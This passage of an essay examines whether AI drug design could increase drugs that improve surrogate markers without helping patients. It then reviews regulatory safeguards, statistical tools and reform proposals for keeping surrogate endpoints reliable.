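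It also isn't clear that drugs with larger effects on a marker do more harm. Companies tested four CETP inhibitors to raise HDL. Torcetrapib raised it less than two of the others did, but it was the only one that increased cardiovascular events. That looks more like a side effect of one molecule than a result of raising HDL too much. The results of trials that tested glucose and hemoglobin targets resemble Gao and colleagues' curve more closely, since moderate treatment helped and more aggressive treatment sometimes did harm.

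One theorem shows that, with independent errors, selecting on a stand-in measure does no worse than picking a candidate at random. This is much less reassuring for drugs, because a random molecule that is active in the body is more likely to poison someone than to cure them. A selected drug could therefore be better than the average candidate and still be worse than no treatment.

Gao and colleagues could also see where the true score began to fall, because checking it took almost no effort. A company may need thousands of patients and several years to find one point on the same curve for a drug. ACCORD, for example, compared only two blood sugar targets, so it couldn't show at what level between them the harm began.

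## Whether AI drug designers would make surrogate failures worse

AI drug design will probably increase the number of drugs that improve a marker without helping patients, because it will produce more drugs overall. The share of drugs that fail this way is much less certain to rise. So far, AI has mostly helped chemists find molecules that bind to a chosen protein, and binding is several steps away from any endpoint regulators accept. No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval by mid-November 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The arguments on both sides are therefore mostly inferences from older drugs and computer experiments.

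### What AI systems optimize today

For a drug to win approval on a surrogate and then help patients, it has to bind to a protein in the body, and acting on that protein has to change the disease. That change then has to show up in the marker and make patients feel better or live longer.

AI design tools mostly work on binding. PharmTech's *Takeda and Iambic Partner for AI Small Molecule Discovery* (2026) describes a platform that models how molecules fit into proteins. The platform adjusts several properties of a molecule at once, in weekly automated rounds of designing, making and testing.

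Some companies also use AI to choose the protein. Santoro (2026), writing for the economics site ProMarket, thinks AI has largely solved the design of molecules but has made little progress on this harder problem. Chemistry follows firm rules and has huge amounts of data, whereas researchers only partly understand the causes of many diseases.

Many of the best-known surrogate failures happened at a step after binding. Flecainide bound to its target and suppressed extra heartbeats as intended, so a better model of binding would not have prevented the deaths in CAST.

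To directly optimize a surrogate such as blood sugar, an AI system would have to predict how much a new molecule will change it in patients. The system would have little data to learn from, since laboratories have tested millions of molecules on proteins but only thousands have ever been given to patients.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the best-known drug for which AI chose both the target and the molecule. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, AI identified the protein TNIK as a target and generated a molecule to block it in about 18 months. The system did not use lung function as a criterion when designing the molecule. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* says it generated molecules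 that could bond to a particular part of TNIK, with a section that filled a deep pocket in the protein.

Insilico Medicine (2025) tested the drug in 71 Chinese patients, who took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The main endpoint was safety. A secondary endpoint was forced vital capacity, the most air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 mL on placebo. Forced vital capacity is a marker because it doesn't directly measure the breathlessness patients notice, but FDA approved nintedanib for the same disease in 2014 because it slowed the decline in forced vital capacity.

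The result is encouraging but noisy, because each group had only about 18 patients. The company first reported a decline of 62.3 mL on placebo, three times the later figure (Fierce Biotech, *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements*). One placebo patient's lung capacity had differed by more than 600 mL between two measurements before treatment. An error that large in one patient would shift the average of 18 people by over 30 mL, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

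The trial provides less evidence about how patients felt. AJMC reports that the quality-of-life data were "largely inconclusive", although coughing improved on the highest dose. Levels of several blood proteins involved in scarring also fell, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. The drop in these proteins suggests the drug does what its designers intended, but it doesn't show that patients benefit.

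The first patient in a larger trial received rentosertib in September 2026. AIAIAI.FYI lists about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centers, with a year of treatment and main results due in October 2029. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) describes a trial of another company's lung fibrosis drug, admilparant, in about 1,255 adults. The main endpoint was the change in lung capacity over a year. The lower dose worked significantly better than placebo, but twice that dose did not, so even a trial of that size can give results that are hard to interpret.

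The rentosertib trial may well show an effect on lung capacity, but it is far too small to show whether the drug prolongs life. Suppose half the patients take a placebo and 10% of that half die within the year. If rentosertib cut the death rate by a quarter, there would be 12 deaths on the drug and 16 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Zasocitinib

The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, Takeda's pill for psoriasis. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme that immune cells use for signaling. The FDA is giving it a faster review and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

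People disagree about whether AI designed the drug. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it by using physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. In Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*, Takeda's program leader, Graham Heap, credits AI with letting chemists design and screen many more compounds to fit the enzyme TYK2. But AIAIAI.FYI quotes Nimbus' head of research, Peter Tummino, as saying that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound identified in 2020. Tummino's caution seems right, since TYK2 was already a known target and much of the software calculated physical forces.

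RTTNews reported that the two main trials measured whether doctors rated the skin clear or almost clear, and whether a score for the disease's extent and severity improved by at least 75%. After 16 weeks, 69% to 71% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. AJMC (2026) reports that over 90% of patients who responded kept the benefit through week 60.

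Clear skin is close to a clinical endpoint because it is what psoriasis patients want. Approval of zasocitinib would therefore be good news for computer-aided chemistry but little evidence about surrogates. The remaining danger is a slow harm that a skin score can't detect. TYK2, the enzyme that zasocitinib blocks, belongs to the JAK family. Several drugs that block other JAK enzymes carry the FDA's most serious warning, after a trial in arthritis patients linked one of them to more heart attacks and cancers.

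### How AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

The wider record of AI-discovered drugs is small. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports an analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues. Of 24 AI-discovered drugs that finished Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 succeeded, compared with a usual rate of about half. Of 10 that finished Phase 2, usually the first real test of whether a drug works, 4 succeeded, in line with the usual rate of about 40%.

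Santoro concludes that AI makes better molecules but doesn't choose better targets, and *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* interprets the figures the same way. This is plausible, but 4 successes out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 74%. The Phase 1 figure may also overstate AI's advantage. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, Bender and colleagues point out that most of these programs work on established biology, where safety problems are less likely.

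Some AI-discovered drugs have already failed. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) lists among the setbacks Verge Genomics' drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, which did not get past an early trial. In 2025, Recursion dropped REC-994, its drug for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain. There were hints on scans that the drug shrank the abnormal vessels, but the effect did not hold up in longer follow-up. These failures did little harm because the companies kept testing and neither drug was on sale.

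### More candidates chosen on the marker

More drugs would mean more surrogate failures even if each surrogate remained as reliable as it is now. Suppose ten drugs a year reach the market on unproven surrogates, and three of them don't help patients. If AI tripled the number of drugs, nine a year wouldn't help, but 21 would, up from seven, so patients could be better off overall.

The bigger problem would be finding out which nine drugs are useless. Three times as many confirmatory trials would compete for the same patients, and many of these trials already run late. If each trial took longer, the useless drugs would stay on sale longer, and companies would design more drugs around the marker before learning that it doesn't reliably predict benefit to patients.

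Companies tested four CETP inhibitors, which raise HDL cholesterol, in large trials. Evacetrapib raised HDL most but didn't reduce cardiovascular events. Anacetrapib raised it second most and was the only one that clearly helped, probably because it lowered LDL and similar particles. If AI had designed a hundred CETP inhibitors by 2004, and the FDA had been willing to approve them for raising HDL, picking the ones that raised it most would probably have produced more drugs like evacetrapib.

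Torcetrapib was more dangerous, but a company with a hundred candidates might have avoided it. The drug raised blood pressure by about five points, which a trial with a few hundred patients would detect, so the company could have picked another molecule. The extra deaths were much harder to detect, because torcetrapib killed about one extra patient in 250 over a year and a half, and a trial that small would probably have had one extra death or none. Having more candidates helps a company avoid harms that show up early, but not harms that appear only in large trials.

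In this imagined history, the most likely result is a market full of expensive drugs that raise HDL but don't help patients, perhaps including a few dangerous ones. In reality, torcetrapib never reached the market, because Pfizer ran a trial with clinical endpoints before seeking approval.

### New mechanisms

AI is attractive partly because it can suggest targets people hadn't considered. For example, a lead investigator on rentosertib said that nobody had previously linked its target, TNIK, to fibrosis. This could lead to many more drugs with new mechanisms, which a surrogate's track record doesn't cover.

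The evidence that lung capacity predicts survival comes from other patients and other drugs. If rentosertib raises lung capacity by slowing the scarring, patients will probably live longer. If it mainly relieves inflammation for a while, lung capacity could improve with little effect on survival. Rentosertib appears to act on both scarring and inflammation, and 12 weeks is too short to tell which effect matters more.

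This seems the most serious way AI could make surrogates less reliable. It could happen with a single drug whose other effects nobody anticipated, without selection among huge numbers of candidates. But if Bender and colleagues are right that most AI programs work on established biology, the risk is lower for now. The evidence behind a surrogate is more likely to apply to a new drug if older drugs have acted on the same target.

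### Trials designed to suit approval

A company could also use AI to simulate its trial thousands of times and choose the dose, patients, laboratory test and endpoint that give the best chance of approval. Companies already make these choices carefully, and each can be reasonable. But FDA suspected that companies had set the doses of PI3K inhibitors too high, and Sarepta's first method for measuring dystrophin greatly exaggerated its drug's effect.

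Santoro thinks the greatest opportunity for AI is in this part of drug development, including finding markers that predict who will respond to a drug. Such markers would be very valuable if "respond" means living longer. But if it means tumor shrinkage, using the same software could fill a trial with patients who do well on the surrogate and benefit little otherwise.

Santoro also warns that cheap drug candidates make it easier to exploit US incentives for rare-disease drugs by dividing a common disease into small groups of patients. Small groups usually mean small trials, so a company that did this would have fewer patients in whom to check the surrogate, even if it only wanted to qualify for the incentives.

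Faster drug discovery could also make surrogates more attractive to companies. The Institute for Progress cites an estimate that bringing a drug to market a year sooner increases research investment by 7% to 23%. If a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test, a surrogate that cuts testing by four years reduces the total from 12 years to eight, a saving of a third. If AI cuts discovery to one year, the same surrogate reduces the total from nine years to five, a saving of 44%. Companies wouldn't need bad motives to favor surrogates more, because testing would take up a larger share of development time.

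Wendy Netter Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, who develops biological drugs, expect this pressure to reach regulators. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, published in August 2026, they predict that companies will push for shorter or smaller trials, and sometimes for approval without a traditional trial of whether the drug works. They also worry that the FDA could become a bottleneck for good drugs.

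### Markers learned by AI

AI can read an existing marker more consistently than people do. In 2025, for example, the European Medicines Agency accepted AIM-NASH, a tool that helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials. Such a tool can reduce measurement errors, but it can't make the biopsy score a better predictor of whether patients live longer.

AI can also find new markers by searching scans, blood tests or medical records for patterns that predict patients' outcomes. Such a marker may be very accurate for untreated patients and still be a poor surrogate. For example, a model trained to predict death from photographs would probably use grey hair as a predictor. If a company then used the model's score as an endpoint, hair dye would improve the score without prolonging life.

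A real drug could mislead such a model in a less obvious way. Radiologists know that bevacizumab can make a brain tumor look smaller on a scan without shrinking it, so they can allow for the effect. A model trained on scans from before the drug existed could wrongly classify the change as shrinkage, and its developers might not know which features it was using.

The risk would be greater if developers used the learned marker both to select drugs and to judge them in trials. They would then tend to select drugs that score well because of the marker's errors, much as molecule generators produced molecules that scored well because of errors in the predictors guiding them. This is an inference from those experiments, and it would apply mainly where the marker responds to things other than the disease.

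Learned markers may be especially tempting in aging research, where a trial that waited for deaths could take decades. The Institute for Progress says many longevity researchers hope to find a surrogate for aging, but warns that getting FDA to qualify a truly new marker for general use could also take decades. Qualifying bone density for osteoporosis took from 2013 to December 2025, even though trials had already collected the data needed to validate it. Slow qualification would delay bad learned markers as well as good ones, unless FDA accepted them for individual drugs, as it has often done with other surrogates.

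### How AI could make surrogate failures rarer

Better design can produce drugs with fewer unintended effects. According to Heap, zasocitinib bound to TYK2 about 1.7 million times more strongly than to the related enzyme JAK1 in laboratory tests. The ratio for deucravacitinib, an older psoriasis drug with the same target, was 87. In a head-to-head trial, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib. Stein Gold, who led the trial, attributed the gap to differences in selectivity and in how long the drugs block an inflammatory signal (*Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, 2026).

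The longer blockade probably matters more than the selectivity. Using volunteers' blood and a model of drug levels in the body, Takeda's researchers predicted that zasocitinib would block 91% of TYK2 activity over a day, and the usual dose of deucravacitinib only 24%. They predicted that neither drug would block more than about 3% of JAK1 activity, so at the doses patients take, the enormous difference in selectivity may matter little for side effects from blocking JAK1. Selectivity could still help indirectly, by letting doctors block TYK2 more completely without affecting related enzymes.

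AI might also learn to predict harm directly. Brody and colleagues tried to predict torcetrapib's effect on blood pressure from early changes in blood proteins and did only slightly better than chance, but larger collections of blood samples and genetic data could improve the method. If predictions of harm improved as fast as predictions of the marker, searching harder could find safer drugs as well as ones that moved the marker more.

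Another reason for optimism is that AI can help researchers find the causes of disease. A system that checked every proposed target and marker against genetic evidence might steer companies away from markers like HDL before they spent years on them. Nobody has yet shown that AI can do this for diseases that scientists barely understand, and Santoro considers the question open.

The cost of human trials also limits how hard anyone can select on a surrogate. Santoro puts the average cost at $4 million for a Phase 1 study and roughly three times that for a Phase 2 study, while Phase 3 trials often cost well over $20 million. No company can therefore measure patients' blood sugar on a million drugs. In the simple selection model, choosing the best of ten candidates worked well even when the score sometimes had very large errors.

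Drug companies were already screening physical collections of millions of compounds before they had modern AI. Santoro reports that the company Absci can now design an antibody by testing fewer than a hundred candidates, and Insilico says it makes and tests about 60 to 200 molecules per project. These figures leave out the many more molecules that the software evaluates and rejects, but they make it harder to argue that AI must greatly increase selection at every stage.

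Even Insilico Medicine, which sells AI drug discovery and developed rentosertib, writes in *AI Meets IPF* that its gains in speed don't matter unless the drugs prove safe and effective in human trials. Epstein and Niazi want regulators to decide which drugs need trials in patients case by case. A near-copy of an existing biological drug may not need another one, because laboratory comparisons can resolve most of the uncertainty. A drug for an untested Alzheimer's target does need a trial, even if a model predicts with high confidence that it will work.

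The Institute for Progress makes the best case for using more surrogates, provided they are good. Surrogates shorten trials, so companies can test more ideas and learn from failures sooner. The argument is about drug development in general, but it is stronger if AI supplies more ideas than the current system can test. A trustworthy surrogate for lung fibrosis, for example, would let researchers compare several AI-designed drugs in the time it now takes to learn whether one prolongs life.

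### What the answer depends on

AI's effect on surrogate failures probably depends most on whether it gets better at predicting harm in patients as fast as it gets better at moving markers. If it does, surrogate failures could become rarer even as AI produces many more drugs. Otherwise, the result will depend heavily on whether confirmatory trials keep up.

| Question | Evidence so far | Data that would help |
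|---|---|---|
| Can AI predict harm as well as it predicts markers? | The torcetrapib forecast was only slightly better than chance | Forecasts that researchers publish before a large trial ends |
| Do drugs that move a marker more also do more unmeasured harm? | No clear pattern among four CETP inhibitors | Clinical results for many drugs with the same target |
| Will AI mostly pursue new mechanisms? | Most current programs use established biology | A count of new targets among AI-discovered drugs entering Phase 3 |
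| Will confirmatory trials keep up? | In 2022, 35 of 104 unfinished trials were late | Completion times as the number of approvals grows |
| Do markers learned by AI predict drugs' effects on patients? | Accuracy in untreated patients is not enough | Trials of drugs the model never saw in training |

The most direct test would compare how many AI-designed drugs and how many conventional drugs approved on the same surrogate went on to help patients. No AI-designed drug has been approved yet, so that comparison is years away. Results for GB-0895, an asthma antibody that its maker says it optimized with AI, should arrive in late 2028 or early 2029, most of a year before those for rentosertib. Two drugs are too few to estimate a failure rate, and a trial of rentosertib that measured only lung capacity would not show whether patients lived longer.

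## Ways to keep surrogates reliable under stronger optimization

No single safeguard would have prevented all the surrogate failures of the past forty years. For example, comparing drugs' effects across many trials might have shown that HDL cholesterol was a poor target, but it couldn't have shown that torcetrapib would raise aldosterone. Every safeguard also takes time or money, and companies could find ways around most of them.

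### Formal qualification and the bone density case

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 required FDA to set up a public process for qualifying markers. Once FDA qualifies a surrogate for a stated use, any company can use it that way without negotiating again. The process is meant to fix the thin and uneven evidence behind many accepted surrogates. Bone mineral density, for osteoporosis, is the only surrogate that has completed it so far.

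A small group of academics began the Study to Advance Bone Mineral Density as an Endpoint (SABRE) in 2013. They collected data on 160,000 patients in 52 randomized trials from about 15 companies, according to the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research's *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint for Use in Osteoporosis Clinical Trials* (2025). Drugs that increased bone density more also prevented more fractures. The Institute for Progress reports a trial-level R-squared above 0.65 for at least one density measure, for both spine and other fractures. That is good evidence, although Wallach's review of chronic disease markers used a higher threshold of 0.72.

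FDA (2025) qualified the percentage change in total hip bone density after 24 months as a surrogate endpoint for late-stage trials in postmenopausal women with osteoporosis. *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD* points out that the qualification supports conclusions about a drug's average effect. An increase in one woman's bone density doesn't show that she will avoid a fracture.

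SABRE needed no new trials, but the team spent about five years finding the data and negotiating for access. Some of the data had changed owners through mergers. The team applied to the FDA in 2018. In March 2024 the agency promised a ruling within ten months (ASBMR, 2024), but it took almost 21.

The project ran on about $2 million, some of it from the National Dairy Council, while a single trial with fractures as its endpoint often costs over $500 million. Companies had little reason to pay more, since their competitors would benefit equally.

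Companies can also bypass qualification. In July 2025, FDA let EnteraBio use bone density as the endpoint in its main trials, five months before it qualified that measure. Two other applications in the program are for liver stiffness, and their sponsors own the technology that measures it. The sponsors are willing to pay for validation, but they also profit if FDA accepts the marker.

The smaller trials that qualification allows can miss rare harms. Merck tested its osteoporosis drug odanacatib in more than 16,000 women. The drug met its goals for effectiveness, but Merck abandoned it because women taking it had more strokes. Suppose such a drug raised the risk of stroke during a trial from 1% to 1.5%. With 8,000 women in each group, there would be about 120 strokes on the drug and 80 on placebo. With 250 in each group, there would be about four on the drug and two or three on placebo, a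 difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Re-testing a surrogate for each new mechanism

In the 1990s, a trial showed that fluoride increased bone density, a surrogate for fracture risk, without reducing fractures. Fluoride changes the chemistry of bone, making it denser but more brittle. To guard against this kind of failure, regulators could require the first drug with a new mechanism to show a clinical benefit before later drugs with that mechanism could rely on the surrogate.

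The SABRE team did some of this testing in advance. Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials* that the marker works for drugs with different mechanisms. FDA's announcement of the qualification doesn't limit the marker to particular mechanisms, so companies could also use it for a future drug that works in an unfamiliar way. The Institute for Progress argues that FDA would now stop a drug like fluoride before it reached patients, because companies must show in animals that higher bone density goes with stronger bone. This safeguard is inexpensive, but few diseases have an animal model as good as the one for osteoporosis.

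The rule would discourage new mechanisms, because the first company to use one would have to pay for the re-testing. A company could also avoid re-testing by arguing that its drug belongs to an older class. Even if one drug per class were tested honestly, the test would miss harms specific to other drugs in the class.

### Auditing old surrogates

FDA's published table of surrogate endpoints doesn't include the evidence for each one. The Federation of American Scientists wants the agency to add a summary of that evidence and have outside advisers review the listed surrogates every year. Under its proposal, Congress would give FDA explicit power to stop accepting surrogates that lack support. Public research agencies would help produce the missing evidence, because a company whose drug is already approved has little reason to pay for a study that might discredit its endpoint.

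Audits could catch surrogates that were always weak and those that have weakened, as delayed progression has in colorectal cancer. FAS cites a review of 15 validation studies that FDA conducted for cancer drugs. Only one of the studies found a strong correlation between a surrogate and survival.

The use of surrogates doesn't closely match the evidence for them. *From Survival to Significance*, Duke Clinical Research Institute's summary of an October 2025 expert meeting, compares two markers. Slower loss of kidney filtration predicts less kidney failure across many treatments, yet FDA has accepted it only in selected settings. Delayed cancer progression is widely used despite its weak links to survival. The experts proposed a formal system for grading surrogates.

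Reviewing more than 200 markers every year would be a lot of work for little new information. Moser (2026) reports in *US FDA Biomarker Qualification Process Improving, But Workload Remains An Issue* that FDA is already struggling with the workload of the much smaller qualification program. It would probably be better to review each marker every few years and whenever a confirmatory trial fails.

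Companies could bias an audit by sharing only the trials in which a marker did well. An established company might welcome the loss of a surrogate if its own drug stayed on sale while competitors had to run longer trials. A strict rule would eliminate markers for rare diseases only because there are too few trials to test them.

Kaltenboeck and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), suggest ways to learn more from each failure. Before a confirmatory trial, FDA would publish how much clinical benefit it expects from a given change in the surrogate. If the trial failed, FDA would publish an "after-action report" on the reasons. With eteplirsen, the agency would have had to commit publicly to how much dystrophin was enough.

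Data from failed trials can be very useful to other companies. When Amicus Therapeutics' cream for a blistering skin disease failed, the company gave its data to a competitor, Amryt. Amryt refocused its own trial on patients whose wounds healed slowly, and its treatment won approval.

### Requiring several markers

Interleukin-2 raised CD4 counts without lowering viral load, so it would have failed a rule requiring a drug to improve both. If two markers each wrongly pass 30% of useless drugs, only 9% of useless drugs will pass both when the errors are independent, but 30% will still pass when both markers pass the same ones.

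The markers therefore have to reflect different causal paths. In the BELLINI trial, venetoclax improved response, residual disease and progression, but more patients taking it died. All three markers measured the cancer, and none measured the drug's toxicity. Torcetrapib improved both LDL and HDL, but blood pressure would have been a more useful second marker.

Requiring more markers also means rejecting more good drugs. In one lung cancer trial, pembrolizumab would have failed any rule requiring longer median progression-free survival, although it reduced deaths. If a company can combine the markers into one score, it can choose weights that let a large gain on one hide a loss on another. A separate minimum for each marker is harder to exploit. The experts at the Duke meeting were interested in a different kind of combination, which ranks outcomes by importance and can include harms and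 clinical results alongside surrogates.

### Keeping some outcomes out of the design objective

A company could also leave some measurements out of the score its software optimizes and use them only to check the finished drug. This would catch candidates that scored well because of errors in the score, much as the control predictors did in the experiments with molecule generators. This check would work well alongside limits that keep the search near molecules for which the predictors are reliable.

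Software can't learn to avoid a harm if the check for it is hidden, so known dangers such as liver damage belong in the objective. A hidden check also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If each bad candidate has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the company tries 100 of them, there is a 99% chance that at least one will pass. An outside laboratory could prevent this by running the check once, on a candidate the company had named in advance.

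Trials with clinical endpoints are the best check of this kind, because developers can't tune a drug to survival data that don't exist yet. The cardiovascular trials that followed FDA's 2008 diabetes guidance revealed empagliflozin's benefit and saxagliptin's risk, neither of which was visible in HbA1c.

### One trial for both approvals

Pralatrexate received accelerated approval for a rare lymphoma in 2009, and fourteen years later its confirmatory trials were still unfinished. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, this was mainly because no trial was underway at approval, and enrollment became harder as the drug became part of ordinary care. A new trial should finish in 2030.

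The single-trial design that FDA now allows for cancer drugs can avoid this delay, because the same patients provide both the early tumor results and the later survival data. Each such trial also adds evidence on whether the surrogate predicts survival.

The company has to pay for a larger trial before it has any sales, which is hard for small firms. Once the drug is on the market, patients in the comparison group may leave the trial to get it. A company could exploit this by running a trial big enough to show tumor shrinkage but too small to show longer survival, then blaming the unclear survival result on the patients who left. FDA can make that harder by agreeing in advance on the number of deaths the final analysis needs.

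### Two statistical tools

Hsiao and colleagues' simulations estimate how wrong the assumptions about a surrogate can be before the surrogate paradox appears. Let μ₁(s) be the average outcome of treated patients whose marker value is *s*, and μ₀(s) the same for untreated patients. If a new trial measures only the marker, the drug's predicted effect is

average of μ₁(s) among treated patients − average of μ₀(s) among untreated patients

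Hsiao and colleagues take both curves from an earlier trial, distort them at random many times and recalculate the effect each time. The *resilience probability* is the share of runs in which the drug does harm, so despite its name, a low value is good. The *resilience bound* is a cautious estimate of the effect, chosen so that, for example, 90% of the runs exceed it. The *resilience set* contains all the kinds of distortion for which this bound is at least zero.

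They tried this on two trials that compared three HIV drugs with two. The first had measured both CD4 count and viral load in 830 patients. They treated the second, with 352 patients, as if it had measured only CD4 count. With moderate distortions, the extra drug made viral load worse in only 1.4% of runs, but much larger distortions made the cautious estimate negative.

A company could make the test easier to pass by allowing for too little distortion. Interleukin-2 might well have passed it, because it raised CD4 counts in a way that no drug in the earlier trial had.

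No trial can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, so we can't see whether the patients whose markers the drug improved are the ones it helped. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that considers a wide range of possibilities that fit the data and finds the way of using the marker that has the best worst-case result across them.

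In the simplest version, the method multiplies the drug's effect on a patient's marker, ΔS, by a number β to predict its effect on that patient's outcome, ΔY. The usefulness of the marker is

average of (ΔY)² − average of (ΔY − βΔS)²

A marker's usefulness is how much it reduces the squared error of the prediction. Setting β to zero ignores the marker, so its usefulness is zero. If no choice of β gives a worst-case usefulness much above zero, the data support the marker only under favorable assumptions.

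One study tested whether an 18-month change in kidney filtration could stand in for the two-year change in a diet trial with 255 patients. It estimated β from each of three other trials in turn and compared the resulting predictions with those of an older method. The diet's directly estimated effect was 1.66.

| Trial used to learn β | Usefulness (0 to 1) | Effect predicted, robust method | Effect predicted, older method |
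|---|---|---|---|
| Another diet trial | 0.28 | 2.34 | 2.33 |
| Dapagliflozin | 0.60 | 1.25 | 1.46 |
| Aliskiren | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.88 |

The robust method avoided a large overestimate with aliskiren but was slightly less accurate with dapagliflozin. All the figures are very uncertain. The marker was the same measurement as the outcome, taken just six months earlier, and one of the three trials gave no robust support for using the marker.

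A good score doesn't rule out the ordinary surrogate paradox. Suppose a drug raises the marker by 3 and the outcome by 1 in half of patients, and lowers the marker by 1 and the outcome by 2 in the other half. The marker scores well because it moves in the same direction as the outcome in every patient. But on average the marker rises by 1 while the outcome falls by 0.5. Liu and colleagues give additional conditions for excluding such cases. Their method also assumes that similar patients respond alike in both trials, which may easily be false for a drug with a new mechanism. An analyst could also narrow the range of possibilities until the marker looked good.

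### The case against tightening

When regulators insist on clinical endpoints, trials can become too expensive to run, as happened with osteoporosis. Trials had to enroll up to 15,000 patients for as long as four years. In AuntMinnie's *FDA green-lights bone scan measurements in osteoporosis trials*, SABRE's Dennis Black said that developing new treatments had become "just not feasible" for companies. The last new drug arrived in 2019, and few others are in trials. About a quarter of people who break a hip die within a year. Patients who never get a drug because nobody could afford to test it are harder to count than those harmed by a bad one, but they matter just as much.

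The best evidence that shorter trials attract investment is the 2015 study that the Institute for Progress cites, in which blood cancers received 112% more private research funding than solid tumors. The study estimates that investment rises by 7% to 23% for each year saved. If that held for osteoporosis, and the bone density endpoint saved two years, investment would rise by about 14% to 51%.

This argument is much stronger for surrogates that predict benefit to patients than for those that don't. The study measured spending rather than patient benefit, and an easy surrogate will attract investment whether or not it predicts anything. In blood cancers, surrogates supported the approval of both imatinib, which extended survival, and the PI3K inhibitors, whose later trials raised concerns that they shortened it.

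FAS replies that removing weak surrogates would help companies, especially small ones, by giving them endpoints they could trust. That is plausible in the long run, but a company that loses its surrogate before anyone has validated a better one will have to run a longer trial.

### Which reforms are law and which are proposals

The three groups disagree mainly about which problem is most urgent. The Institute for Progress wants more good surrogates and blames their scarcity on scattered data, lack of funding and slow qualification. FAS is most concerned about weak surrogates that stay in use. ICER concentrates on accelerated approval, including what patients know and what insurers pay.

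| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Public qualification of surrogates | Law since 2016 |
| FDA power to require that confirmatory trials be underway, and faster withdrawal | Law since 2022 |
| Randomized trials preferred for cancer drugs, with one trial for both approvals | FDA guidance |
| Drug labels that describe the uncertainty about benefit | FDA guidance |
| Published evidence for every listed surrogate | Proposed by FAS |
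| Yearly reviews and explicit power to drop weak surrogates | Proposed by FAS; the power would need a new law |
| Published predictions of benefit and after-action reports | Proposed by ICER; disclosing company data would probably need a new law |
| Outside advisers for every accelerated approval, and public risk ratings | Proposed by ICER |
| Formal grades for surrogates | Proposed at the Duke meeting |

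Insurers could use a poor risk rating from ICER as a reason not to pay for a drug, a danger that Kaltenboeck and colleagues acknowledge. The insurer Independence Blue Cross has already announced that it won't cover drugs with accelerated approval for their first 18 months. Requiring FDA to consult outside advisers would achieve little unless the agency took their votes more seriously than it did with aducanumab.
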